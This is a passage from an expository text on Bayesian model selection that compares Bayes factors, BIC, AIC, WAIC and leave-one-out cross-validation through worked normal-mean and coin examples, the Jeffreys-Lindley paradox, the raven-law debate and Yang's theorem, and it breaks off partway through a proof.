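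The normal-mean example from the previous section, with a prior standard deviation of 1, shows the difference. The observed average is 0.5 in the middle column below. In the last column it is exactly zero, which is the best possible result for the smaller model.

| Measurements | Average 0.5: Bayes factor for the larger model | Average 0: Bayes factor for the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 7.1 |
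| 100 | 23,600 | 10 |
| 200 | 4.5 billion | 14 |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10⁵² | 32 |

To reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of a zero mean, a researcher would need about a million measurements that average exactly zero. This is because the larger model includes means arbitrarily close to zero, so no data can rule it out. The smaller model is favoured only because the larger model's prior gave some probability to values that turned out to be wrong. A well-run study with 100 participants may therefore be unable to produce a Bayes factor much above 10 for "no effect".

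Slowly accumulating evidence is a bigger problem when there are many candidate models. Suppose the true regression leaves out many useless variables. Each model that adds one of them has a Bayes factor of around 1/√n relative to the true model. With √n useless variables and equal prior probabilities, these models together have about as much posterior probability as the true model, although each has much less on its own. Chib and Kuffner cite a result by Johnson and Rossell in which the posterior probability of the true model tends to zero when the number of variables grows like √n. This does not contradict the proof, because the Bayes factor still favors the true model in each pairwise comparison.

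### One score for the whole learning history

The marginal likelihood can also be read as a record of forecasts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In logarithms,

$$\log p(x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid x^{i-1}).$$

Each term is the logarithm of the model's posterior predictive probability for observation i, given only the observations before it. The first term is computed by averaging over the prior, since there are no earlier observations.

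This explains Watanabe's relation between free energy and generalisation loss. One more observation raises the free energy by

$$F_{n+1} - F_n = -\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x^n).$$

If the next observation comes from the same distribution q as the others, the expected value of the right-hand side, given the data so far, is the generalisation loss Gₙ. Averaging over the first n observations as well gives E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ].

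The BIC penalty also comes out of the chain-rule sum. The expected estimation error, about 1/(2i) per parameter after i observations, adds up to roughly

$$\frac d2\Big(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\Big) \approx \frac d2 \ln n,$$

apart from a constant. With one parameter and 100 observations, the total is about 2.6, and more than half of it comes from the first ten terms. (The approximation is crude for the very first forecasts, which depend heavily on the prior.) A forecaster who already has 100 observations will pay only about 0.005 on the next forecast, but the marginal likelihood still counts the 2.6 already paid. A larger model can therefore have the worse total after it has started to make the better forecasts, which van Erven and colleagues call the catch-up phenomenon.

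Is it odd for the score to depend on an order of observations that may mean nothing? Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, remove the order by averaging over all of them. Let S(p) be the leave-p-out score: hold out p observations, forecast each of them from the remaining n − p, take the average log predictive probability, and repeat for every possible choice of the p. Then

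$$\log p(x^n) = \sum_{p=1}^n S(p).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the chain rule gives the same total in any order if the model treats the observations as exchangeable. The terms can be arranged in a table with one row for each of the n! orders and one column for each position. Every row adds up to log p(xⁿ), so the column averages do too. Column i holds the log scores for predicting one observation from i − 1 others, and every such combination appears equally often, so the column's average is the leave-p-out score with p = n − i + 1.

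LOO is the single term with p = 1. In the term with p = n, the model forecasts every observation from the prior alone. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms use, on average, less than 5% of the data to make their forecasts. They conclude that a score that includes so many forecasts based on so little data can depend heavily on the prior.

### The same data, three priors and opposite answers

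Suppose 100 measurements with standard deviation 1 have an average of 0.25, which is z = 2.5 standard errors from zero and gives a P-value of 0.012. The two models are the same as before, except that the larger one's prior now has standard deviation τ. The Bayes factors below come from the formula in the previous section.

| τ | Bayes factor for the larger model | Mean of its next forecast | Standard deviation of its next forecast |
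|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.2475 | 1.0049 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.2500 | 1.0050 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.2500 | 1.0050 |

If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the larger model under the narrowest prior, and about 44 to 1 against it under the widest. The forecasts are practically the same in all three rows. If one of the three forecasts were exactly right, using another would add at most about 0.000003 to the expected loss.

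Almost all of the change comes from the first forecast. The model with τ = 100 spreads this forecast over values within a few hundred of zero, so it gives a value near zero only about a tenth of the density that the model with τ = 10 does. After one measurement, the two models make nearly the same forecasts, but the factor of ten stays in the marginal likelihood.

This is one form of the *Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, which Mattei describes as the tendency of very diffuse priors to select the simplest model regardless of the data. In Mattei's example, wind speed, temperature and solar radiation all look useful for modelling daily ozone levels in New York under ordinary priors. As the prior on their coefficients gets wider, the posterior probability that each one matters falls, until all three appear useless.

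Dennis Lindley's 1957 version changes the sample size instead. If z stays fixed while n grows, the P-value stays the same but the Bayes factor in favour of the smaller model goes to infinity, as Robert (2013) explains in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that the paradox can be restated with a prior variance that goes to infinity. This is possible because n and τ appear in the Bayes factor formula only in the product nτ². With τ = 1 and z = 2.5, samples of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 give the same three Bayes factors as the table.

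Lindley's version does not contradict consistency. If the true mean is not zero, z grows like √n instead of staying at 2.5. With a million measurements, z = 2.5 means an average of 0.0025, which is more probable if the mean is exactly zero than if it is most of the other values that a prior with τ = 1 allows.

The calculation with τ = 100 is also correct. That prior gives only 0.8% probability to a mean between −1 and 1, so someone who really held it should take an average of 0.25 as support for a mean of zero. But analysts often choose wide priors to avoid committing themselves. A wide prior is usually harmless when they estimate a mean from plenty of data, but in a Bayes factor it amounts to a strong claim that the effect is large.

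### How to detect the problem

The simplest check is to recompute the Bayes factor over a range of priors, which Kass and Raftery (1995) call important and feasible. In the example, the Bayes factor peaks at 5.5 when τ = 0.23 and falls below 1 once τ exceeds 2.26. So no normal prior centred on zero can make these data strong evidence for the larger model, and an analyst who finds both τ = 1 and τ = 5 reasonable cannot say which model the data support. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that in this setting, for any result significant at the 5% level, some prior variances make the Bayes factor favour the larger model and others make it favour the smaller one.

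Fong and Holmes analysed 332 cases from a data set on diabetes among the Pima people, and asked whether a measure of family history improved a model that already included glucose and blood pressure. With their first prior, the Bayes factor favoured including family history by 2.9 to 1. When they multiplied the prior variance by ten, it favoured leaving family history out by 1.05 to 1. The posterior distribution of the family-history coefficient looked the same under both priors, and was clearly away from zero. Neither Bayes factor is strong evidence, but the change between them must come from the prior, because the data and the estimates stayed the same.

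An analyst can also simulate data from the prior before looking at the real measurements. With τ = 100, the simulated averages are typically tens of units from zero. If nobody in the field would believe such results, the prior is too wide for a Bayes factor. BIC also gives a rough comparison, corresponding here to a Bayes factor of about 2.3, close to the result for τ = 1. But BIC behaves like a Bayes factor with a unit information prior, which may not suit the problem.

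Fong and Holmes recommend leaving the early forecasts out of the score. The analyst trains each model on some of the data, computes the marginal likelihood only for the rest, and averages its logarithm over many splits. They tested this on 100 points scattered around a straight line with slope 0.5. The marginal likelihood of all 100 points favoured the line over a constant by about 13 to 1 when the prior variance of the slope was 1, but favoured the constant by about 7 to 1 when it was 10,000. When ten points were used for training, the score favoured the line with either prior. In the normal-mean example, using ten of the 100 measurements for training changes the three Bayes factors to about 3.6, 3.4 and 3.4, if the sample variance is 1.

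But if a fixed fraction of the data always goes to training, the score no longer selects the true model consistently. If that fraction is a tenth, the score's penalty for learning the parameters is about ½ ln 10, or 1.15, per parameter at every sample size. Because this penalty doesn't grow, the score keeps a fixed chance of choosing a model that is too large. A training set that stops growing avoids this problem. One of the defaults that Fong and Holmes suggest trains on a tenth of the data, up to a limit of ten observations per parameter.

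## Choosing the best predictor: cross-validation, WAIC and AIC

An analyst who wants good forecasts needs an estimate of each model's generalisation loss, the expected log loss on a new observation. The log loss on the data in hand is easy to compute but too low, because the analyst fitted the parameters to those data. AIC, LOO and WAIC correct for this in different ways. All three can favour a model with a useless parameter however large the sample is, and statisticians disagree about how much that matters.

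### Why each parameter costs one unit of log likelihood

Suppose we have n normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean μ. The maximum likelihood estimate of μ is the sample average x̄, and the log likelihood of these measurements is higher at x̄ than at μ by exactly n(x̄ − μ)²/2. For n new measurements, μ gives the highest expected log likelihood, and predicting with x̄ instead lowers it by the same n(x̄ − μ)²/2. On average, the training data therefore overstate the fit by the mean of n(x̄ − μ)², which is 1 because x̄ has variance 1/n.

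The argument carries over to d parameters in a large sample. Let θ* be the true parameter value and A the curvature matrix from the derivation of BIC. Near its peak, the log likelihood satisfies

$$\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\mathsf T} A\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

By Wilks's theorem, twice the left-hand side is about d on average. Fitting the parameters therefore gains d/2 on the training data. New data have about the same curvature, but their expected log likelihood peaks at θ*, so using $\hat\theta$ loses another d/2. The two halves add up to d, one unit for each parameter. Akaike's estimate of the log likelihood of n new observations is

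$$\ell(\hat\theta) - d,$$

and AIC is this number multiplied by −2. Both halves assume that the model contains the true distribution.

Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari stress in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) that such a correction is correct only on average, at best. In the normal-mean example, the fitting error it should remove is more than 1 in about a third of samples and less than 0.1 in a quarter of samples.

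### Leaving out one observation at a time

LOO needs no correction term, because each forecast comes from a fit that never used the observation in question:

$$\mathrm{LOO} = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the data except $x_i$. Each fit has one observation fewer than the analyst really has, which makes the forecasts very slightly worse. In large samples this hardly matters.

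Why does this agree with AIC, as Stone showed in 1977? Suppose each forecast uses the maximum likelihood estimate, and let $s_i$ be the gradient of $\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ at $\hat\theta$. Leaving out observation i moves the estimate by about $-A^{-1}s_i$, which lowers the log probability of $x_i$ by $s_i^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}s_i$. Adding up over all observations gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i\mid\hat\theta_{-i}) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^n s_i^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}s_i.$$

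If the model is true, the matrices $s_is_i^{\mathsf T}$ add up to approximately A. The last sum is then close to d, the trace of the d × d identity matrix, so the right-hand side is Akaike's estimate. Bayesian LOO has the same limit in ordinary models, because the prior matters less as the data grow.

### Computing LOO from one set of posterior draws

Most Bayesian models have no formula for the posterior, so a program draws a few thousand parameter values from it instead. Refitting the model n times can take days. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) set out fast ways to compute both LOO and WAIC from a single fit. For LOO, the steps are:

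1. Draw S parameter values θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior given all the data, and compute $p(x_i\mid\theta_s)$ for every observation and every draw.
2. For observation i, give draw s the weight $w_{is} = 1/p(x_i\mid\theta_s)$. The full posterior contains the factor $p(x_i\mid\theta)$, and dividing by it removes the influence of $x_i$.
3. Smooth the largest weights, as described below.
4. Average $p(x_i\mid\theta_s)$ over the draws using these weights:

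$$\hat p(x_i\mid x_{-i}) = \frac{\sum_s w_{is}\,p(x_i\mid\theta_s)}{\sum_s w_{is}}.$$

5. Take logarithms and add them up over all the observations.

We can check this method on the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses. The weight for a hidden head is 1/θ, and its exact posterior average is 101/60. Without smoothing, the formula in step 4 gives the reciprocal of that average, 60/101, which is the same forecast as the direct calculation.

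Step 3 deals with draws under which $x_i$ is very improbable. These draws get very large weights, so a few of them can determine the whole forecast. *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values. With 4,000 draws, it smooths about 190 weights. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. With more than 2,000 draws, the forecast for an observation is reliable if its k̂ is at most 0.7. A higher value usually means that the observation shifts the posterior so much that few draws lie where the posterior would be without it.

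Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested this rule on 37 combinations of models and data sets, many of them chosen because they were difficult. They ran each method up to 100 times on the same data, so that only the random draws changed. The smoothed method was accurate when every k̂ was at most 0.7. Above that, it tended to make models look better than they were, and an estimate of this bias from the same draws was mostly 4 to 17 times too small.

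They also found that refitting the model for every observation, which most people treat as exact, can fail. Each refit also yields a limited number of draws, and if draws that give the held-out observation a reasonable probability are rare, a typical run misses them and the observation's score comes out too low. For a Poisson model of cockroach counts, which allows too little variation, the total score was 17 log units too low. With a negative-binomial model, which allows more variation, every method came within about 1 unit of the reference value. In a case like the Poisson model, the analyst should improve the model before using more computing time to estimate its score.

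Vehtari and Bockting recommend accepting the smoothed total if every k̂ is at most 0.7 and the predicted error of the total is below 1. Otherwise, the analyst moves on to methods that need more computation. The last of these, which they call the CV bridge, combines the draws from each refit with the draws from the full fit. All these checks concern errors in computing LOO, and even an exactly computed LOO can still be a poor estimate of how well the model predicts new data.

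### WAIC

WAIC starts from the fit to the training data and subtracts a penalty, as AIC does, but it takes both parts from the posterior draws. The steps are:

1. Compute the same table of $p(x_i\mid\theta_s)$.
2. For each observation, average the probabilities over the draws and take the logarithm. Add these up to get the training score.
3. For each observation, compute the variance of $\log p(x_i\mid\theta_s)$ over the draws. Add these up to get the penalty.
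4. Subtract the penalty from the training score.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{WAIC} = \sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p(x_i\mid\theta_s)\Big) - \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_s\big[\log p(x_i\mid\theta_s)\big].$$

Many programs multiply the result by −2 to put it on the same scale as AIC. Watanabe's original version instead divides by n and changes the sign, so it estimates the generalisation loss for one observation.

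For the unknown-bias model and 60 heads in 100 tosses, the three methods nearly coincide:

| Method | Training score | Penalty | Estimate for 100 new tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, divided by −2 | −67.301 | 1 | −68.301 |
| WAIC | −67.302 | 0.994 | −68.296 |
| LOO | not used | none | −68.296 |

The WAIC penalty estimates an *effective number of parameters*, which can be smaller than the actual number if the prior supplies some of the information. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a mean that must be positive but otherwise has a flat prior. If the measurements average close to zero, the constraint provides about half the information and the effective number is about 1/2. If the average is far above zero, the constraint is irrelevant and the effective number is about 1. AIC would count eight parameters for the separate effects of eight schools, but the effective number may be anywhere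 between one and eight, depending on how similar the effects are likely to be under the prior.

Watanabe proved that WAIC and Bayesian LOO agree in large samples, even for singular models. They can differ when an observation's forecast depends mostly on that observation. Suppose a school has only one pupil in the data. LOO forecasts the pupil's result from other schools alone, whereas WAIC starts from a fit that includes it. Gelman and colleagues warn that such differences can be noticeable in hierarchical models and flexible regressions. LOO is usually the safer choice there, since it leaves out the result being forecast and k̂ indicates when the computation is unreliable.

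### Why a useless parameter can survive in any sample

Suppose the true mean of the measurements is exactly zero. The small model fixes the mean at zero and the large one estimates it. Let z be the average divided by its standard error, as before. With plenty of data and any fixed prior that is smooth around zero, AIC (divided by −2), WAIC and LOO all give the large model a lead of about

$$\frac{z^2}{2} - 1.$$

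The large model wins when z² is above 2. Since z has a standard normal distribution at every sample size, the probability of this is

$$\Pr(\chi^2_1 > 2) = 0.157,$$

whether there are a hundred measurements or a million. BIC's rate of the same mistake falls towards zero instead.

More data do not help because the difference in the scores stays small. Estimating the mean adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss of each forecast, which comes to about 1/2 over n forecasts, whatever n is. The small model therefore leads by 1/2 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is larger, at 0.71, and the ratio of the two does not change as n grows. The formula also explains why the LOO lead stayed close to 1 in the table of coin tosses near the start, where z was close to 2 in every row.

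The lead is also misleading, because the large model loses by z²/2 on n new measurements. It therefore predicts worst in the samples where its score is best. At z = 2, it leads by 1 in the scores but loses by 2 on the new measurements.

The number of mistakes grows with the number of useless parameters. If a regression has 20 useless variables that are unrelated to each other, AIC keeps about three of them on average and has about a 3% chance of dropping all 20.

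Jun Shao showed in 1993 that cross-validation in linear regression can find the true model if it holds out much more of the data. Suppose the analyst trains on m of the n measurements, forecasts the others, and averages over every possible split. In the normal-mean example, the large model then wins if

$$z^2 > 1 + \frac nm.$$

LOO trains on m = n − 1 points, which puts the cut-off at about 2. Training on half the data raises the cut-off to 3 and lowers the error rate to 8.3%. Training on a tenth raises it to 11, with an error rate of 0.09%. For the error rate to tend to zero, n/m must grow without limit, so the held-out fraction must tend to one. The training set must also grow, or the large model could not learn a small real effect.

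If the training set has m = n/(ln n − 1) measurements, the cut-off is ln n, the same as for BIC. With 10,000 measurements, m is only about 1,200. The score then measures how well each model forecasts after training on about 1,200 measurements, although the analyst will use all 10,000. A large model that needs more than 1,200 measurements to become the better forecaster will score worse.

### The dispute over laws without exceptions

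In *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Gronau and Wagenmakers used three simple examples to argue that LOO fails as a measure of evidence. The first is about laws such as "all ravens are black". One model fixes the proportion of black ravens at 1, and the other gives it a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The data are n ravens, all of them black.

The law gives these data probability 1. The other model gives them probability

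$$\int_0^1 \theta^n\,d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

so the Bayes factor in favour of the law is n + 1. For LOO, the law again forecasts every raven perfectly. The other model, having seen the remaining n − 1 black ravens, gives the hidden one probability n/(n + 1) of being black. Multiplying the n forecasts gives a ratio in favour of the law of

$$\Big(\frac{n+1}{n}\Big)^n = \Big(1+\frac1n\Big)^n \to e \approx 2.72.$$

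| Black ravens seen | Bayes factor for the law | LOO ratio for the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 101 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2.72 |

The Bayes factor multiplies the law's advantage at every stage of learning, 2/1 × 3/2 × … × (n + 1)/n, which equals n + 1. LOO uses only the last of these factors, raised to the power n. As n grows, that factor approaches 1 fast enough that the LOO product levels off.

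Gronau and Wagenmakers found the same limit of e for a coin with exactly half heads and for measurements that average exactly zero. Converted to a weight between 0 and 1, the ratio gives the simple model at most about 0.73 in the limit. Harold Jeffreys described evidence of this strength as "not worth more than a bare comment". In the raven example, the limit also depends on the prior. With the prior Jeffreys recommended for proportions, which puts more probability near 0 and 1, the ratio falls from 2 after one black raven towards 1.65, so each further black raven lowers the support for the law.

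They attribute the problem to giving both models almost all the data before the test. The law has nothing to learn from that data, so only its rival benefits. They also quote O'Hagan and Forster's observation that AIC corresponds to a Bayes factor that sets aside a fifth of the data for training, and see no general reason why a fifth should be right.

Vehtari and colleagues published their reply online in November 2018 and in the journal's 2019 volume. They did not dispute the mathematics. They first objected to turning LOO scores into weights in this way while ignoring the uncertainty in the scores. They preferred stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best. Stacking gives the law a weight of 1 after any number of black ravens, but Vehtari and colleagues admitted that this happens because the data have no variation. If one raven in a million were white, an observer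 would almost certainly see the same data, and stacking would still give the law all the weight.

Their second objection was that real problems are nearly always M-open, so a method's ability to find the true model matters little. Their third was that after many black ravens the large model's posterior is concentrated near 1, so the two models make practically the same predictions. For prediction, Vehtari and colleagues usually prefer the larger model, provided it passes their checks, because it allows for more uncertainty. They conceded that cross-validation is bad at choosing between models with small differences, and that having many similar models makes the problem worse.

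An earlier online response, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, argued that the experiments favoured the simple model more than one would expect. The formula for the lead supports this in the coin and normal-mean examples. Data that match the simple model perfectly have z = 0 and give it the largest possible lead, 1, whereas data drawn from that model give it an average lead of only 1/2.

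Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, used the raven example against the Bayes factor. Suppose one white raven turns up among millions of black ones. The law "all ravens are black" gave that event probability zero, so the Bayes factor rejects the law with certainty in favour of a model in which "no ravens are black" was initially just as plausible as "all ravens are black". Most scientists would say the law was nearly right. Navarro calls the example silly and says it proves little about Bayes factors in practice, and she thinks the same of the original examples.

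Her more serious worry is that scientists want theories to work in experiments unlike those that produced the data. She and Michael Lee asked people how similar nine coloured shapes were. The statistically best description of the answers placed the shapes in a space with four dimensions. That description predicted poorly how people would sort the same shapes into categories, and the researchers needed six dimensions for this task. They could not have discovered this from LOO or a Bayes factor computed from the similarity ratings alone, because both evaluate a model on data from the first task.

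In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) replied that mathematical psychologists want to understand the mind, and that prediction is usually a means to that end. They also rejected the argument that models shouldn't be given probabilities in M-open problems, where none of the models is true. Suppose the chance that a transplanted tumour grows in a mouse is (1/2)ᵏ, where k is an unknown number of genes. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities whether we call k a parameter or call each value of k a separate model. Anyone who refuses to give probabilities to models because none is true should therefore refuse to give them to parameter values too, but LOO itself requires probabilities for parameter values.

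That argument shows that Bayes' rule treats models and parameters alike, but not that the resulting probabilities lead to good forecasts when every model is false. Gronau and Wagenmakers are still right on the original question. LOO cannot provide strong evidence for an exact law, however many observations agree with it, and stacking avoids this only by taking data without variation at face value. This failure barely affects forecasts. After 100 black ravens, the larger model gives the next one a 99% chance of being black, which adds 0.01 to the loss if the law is true.

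In a third commentary, Shiffrin and Chandramouli propose comparing models that do not overlap and replacing the exact law with a range, as a practical solution. Suppose the law is that at least 99% of ravens are black, and its rival is that fewer than 99% are, each with a uniform prior over its range. The rival can no longer match the law's predictions, because it can never give a black raven more than a 99% chance. After 1,000 black ravens, the LOO ratio is about 23,000 to 1 in favour of the law. A single white raven also no longer refutes the law. The scientist has to specify how many exceptions the law allows, but in most sciences that is a better question than whether there are any.

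### How far to trust a difference in LOO

Software usually reports a LOO difference with a standard error, which is √n times the standard deviation of the n individual differences. Vehtari (2020), in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, notes that people have treated the uncertainty as normally distributed since at least the 1980s, with surprisingly little theory to justify it. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) supplied some of that theory in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* and found that the standard error is often too small. It can be unreliable when the models make very similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when there are fewer than about 100 observations.

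The normal-mean example shows how the standard error can mislead when two models make similar predictions. If the true mean is zero, the reported standard error is close to the size of z. At z = 0.2, the small model leads by 0.98 with a standard error of about 0.2, which looks like a clear win, but its real advantage over n new measurements is 0.02. The error in the large model's lead is z² − 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a very skewed distribution at every sample size. Sivula and colleagues prove that in regression with a fixed noise variance and one useless variable, this skew remains however large the sample.

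They also simulated pairs of regressions with between 16 and 1,024 observations, using 2,000 data sets for each setting. The standard error was mostly too small when the extra variable had little or no effect, or when there were few observations. One extreme outlier could bias the LOO difference in either direction, so they advise checking the models before comparing them. Similar problems appeared in Poisson and hierarchical models, and with tenfold cross-validation. But the normal approximation worked well with 128 observations and a moderate effect.

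As a rule of thumb, Vehtari advises users to treat any difference below 4 as small, and to look at the standard error only if the difference is larger. (The scale is the total log score, before any multiplication by −2.) In the normal-mean example, a lead of 4 requires z² to be above 10, which happens in only 0.16% of samples if the extra parameter is useless. Gelman and Rubin's 100,000 measurements with an average of 0.01 give a difference of almost exactly 4. Sivula and colleagues point out that when the difference is below 4, an analyst is unlikely to lose much accuracy by choosing either model, and can learn more from the posterior distribution of the extra parameter than from the LOO difference.

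### Picking the best of many models

The rule of thumb is for comparing two models. An analyst who compares many and keeps the one with the best score will tend to choose a model that was lucky in this sample. Suppose the analyst has 100 useless variables, unrelated to each other, and tries adding each one separately to a regression. The best of them will typically have a z-score of about 2.7 in absolute value and improve LOO by about 2.6. On the same number of new observations, it will make the total score about 3.6 worse. The chance that at least one of the 100 improves LOO by more than 4 is about 14%, compared with 0.16% for a single variable chosen in advance.

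The bias grows if the analyst repeats the search, adding the best remaining variable each time. McLatchie and Vehtari (2024) proposed a quick way to estimate and correct it using order statistics, which describe how large the best of several noisy scores will be by chance alone. A slower alternative is nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire search inside each training set and tests the selected model on data not used to choose it.

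When there are only a few models, Sivula and colleagues suggest comparing each with the best-scoring one, and averaging the predictions if no model is clearly better. When there are many, they advise against choosing directly by cross-validation, and suggest fitting one large model and looking for a smaller one that gives nearly the same predictions.

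## Where the two choices disagree: a worked example and Yang's theorem

The normal-mean example is simple enough to show exactly when seeking the true model and seeking good forecasts lead to different choices, and how much worse the wrong choice is. As before, we have n independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The small model fixes the mean μ at zero, and the large model estimates it by the sample average x̄. Let z = √n x̄ be the average divided by its standard error.

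The cut-off for z² is 2 for AIC, about 2 for LOO and WAIC, and ln n for BIC. BIC is stricter than AIC when there are eight or more measurements. With 100 measurements, they disagree whenever x̄ is between 1.41 and 2.15 standard errors from zero. Which one chooses better in those samples depends on μ.

### Four ranges for the true mean

The small model centres its forecast on zero, so its excess log loss is μ²/2. The large model centres its forecast on x̄, so its excess log loss is (x̄ − μ)²/2, or 1/(2n) on average. The large model therefore forecasts better on average when the true mean is more than one standard error from zero (nμ² > 1).

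BIC needs a larger mean than that. The average value of z² is nμ² + 1, which exceeds BIC's cut-off of ln n only when nμ² is above ln n − 1. The probability that BIC selects the large model reaches one half at a slightly larger mean, when nμ² is about ln n. The table shows four true means with n = 100, where the large model's excess loss is always 0.005.

| True mean μ | nμ² | Excess loss of the small model | AIC selects the large model | BIC selects the large model |
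|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00125 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | 0.01125 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.125 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

If μ is zero, the small model is true and also forecasts best. BIC selects it in 97% of samples and AIC in 84%, so BIC is the better rule for either purpose.

At μ = 0.05 the small model is false, but its excess loss is only a quarter of the large model's. BIC selects the small model in 95% of samples, which is the wrong choice for finding the true model but a good one for forecasting. No other rule could reliably find the true model here either, because a mean half a standard error from zero barely changes the data.

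At μ = 0.15 the large model is true and has less than half the excess loss of the small one, so it is the better choice for both aims. AIC selects it with probability 0.54 and BIC with probability 0.26. BIC therefore usually picks the small model, which is false and predicts worse. BIC's consistency guarantees only that its probability of selecting the true model approaches one as the number of measurements grows. For this mean, that probability reaches one half at about 244 measurements.

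At μ = 0.5 the evidence is so strong that the two rules almost always agree, and both are right.

Collecting more data does not remove the range of means in which BIC tends to be wrong on both counts. The range runs from 0.1 to about 0.21 with 100 measurements, from 0.01 to 0.030 with 10,000, and from 0.001 to 0.0037 with a million. The means in it get smaller, but its upper end rises from 2.1 standard errors to 3.0 and then 3.7. At that upper end, the error from wrongly using zero therefore grows relative to the error from estimating the mean.

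### The cost of selecting a model and then estimating

Suppose the analyst estimates μ by x̄ if the rule selects the large model and by zero if it selects the small one. Let R(μ) be the expected squared error of this estimate. A forecast centred on the estimate has an excess log loss of R(μ)/2. Multiplying R by n makes different sample sizes comparable, because an analyst who always uses the large model has nR = 1 for every μ and every n. No estimator has a smaller worst-case nR, so 1 is the benchmark.

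Write t for the rule's cut-off on the absolute value of z, which is √2 for AIC and √(ln n) for BIC. Let δ = √n μ be the true mean in standard errors, a = t − δ and b = t + δ. With φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function,

$$nR = a\varphi(a) + b\varphi(b) + [1-\Phi(a)] + [1-\Phi(b)] + \delta^2\,[\Phi(a)+\Phi(b)-1].$$

The first four terms come from the error in estimating μ by x̄ when the rule selects the large model. The last term is the probability of selecting the small model times δ², the scaled squared error of estimating μ as zero.

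| Rule | n | nR at μ = 0 | nR with δ at the rule's own cut-off | Largest nR over all μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | any | 0.57 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| BIC | 100 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| BIC | 10,000 | 0.027 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| BIC | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

The formula for AIC contains n only through δ, so for a given δ its risk relative to the benchmark is the same at every sample size. That risk ranges from 43% below the benchmark, when the mean is zero, to 65% above it, when the mean is about 1.9 standard errors from zero. BIC's risk is almost zero when the mean is zero, but near its cut-off the risk rises further above the benchmark as n grows. There BIC selects the small model in about half of all samples, and n times the loss is about ln n in each of them, so nR is roughly ½ + ½ ln n.

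With 100 measurements and μ = 0.15, nR is 1.56 for AIC and 2.14 for BIC. Even AIC does worse here than always fitting the mean. Its advantage over BIC is that selection increases its nR by only a bounded amount.

### Yang's theorem

Could a cleverer rule keep BIC's consistency without the growing cost? Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that for regression the answer is no. Kim (2017) sets out the theorem and its proof in a set of slides. The theorem concerns data of the form

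$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

where the errors are independent and normal with a constant variance, and each candidate model is a linear family of functions f. The risk R is the expected squared error of the fitted function, averaged over the observed values of x. The conditions on the list of candidates are:

1. It contains two nested models, and the smaller is a linear subspace of the larger.
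2. The larger model contains a function that is orthogonal to everything in the smaller one. The average square of this function over the observed x stays between two positive constants as n grows, so the data keep providing information about the extra coefficient.
3. The smaller model contains some function f₀ that belongs to no other candidate, except those that contain the whole smaller model. If f₀ is the truth, a consistent rule must therefore select the smaller model.

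Under these conditions, every selection rule that is consistent satisfies

$$n \sup_{f} R(f) \to \infty,$$

where the supremum is over all f in the larger model. The minimax rate in that model is 1/n, so the consistent rule misses it by a factor that grows without limit. The normal-mean example meets all three conditions. The smaller model contains only the function 0, which serves as f₀, the larger contains all constant functions, and the orthogonal function is the constant 1.

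AIC does attain the minimax rate. *The AIC-BIC dilemma* (Song, 2020) explains the bound behind this result, which holds if the number of candidates with m parameters grows at most exponentially in m. Each candidate has an approximation error, which is the squared error of its best approximation to f, averaged over the observed x. If the noise variance is 1, AIC's risk is at most a constant times the smallest value, among the candidates, of the approximation error plus the number of parameters divided by n. If a model with m parameters is true, its approximation error is zero, so AIC's worst-case risk over that model is at most a constant times m/n.

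The theorem leaves open whether a consistent rule can also forecast well for each fixed truth. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) notes that Yang later found a rule that behaves like BIC when a candidate with finitely many parameters is true and like AIC when none is. The worst-case forecasting error of such a rule must still grow relative to 1/n.

### A proof for the normal mean

A consistent rule almost always selects the small model when μ = 0, and data with mean c/√n are too similar to data with mean 0 for the rule to behave differently.

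Let εₙ be the probability that the rule selects the large model when μ = 0. Consistency requires εₙ → 0. Now fix a number c, which can be as large as we like, and suppose the mean is c/√n. The ratio of the probability density of the data under this mean to their density under a mean of zero is

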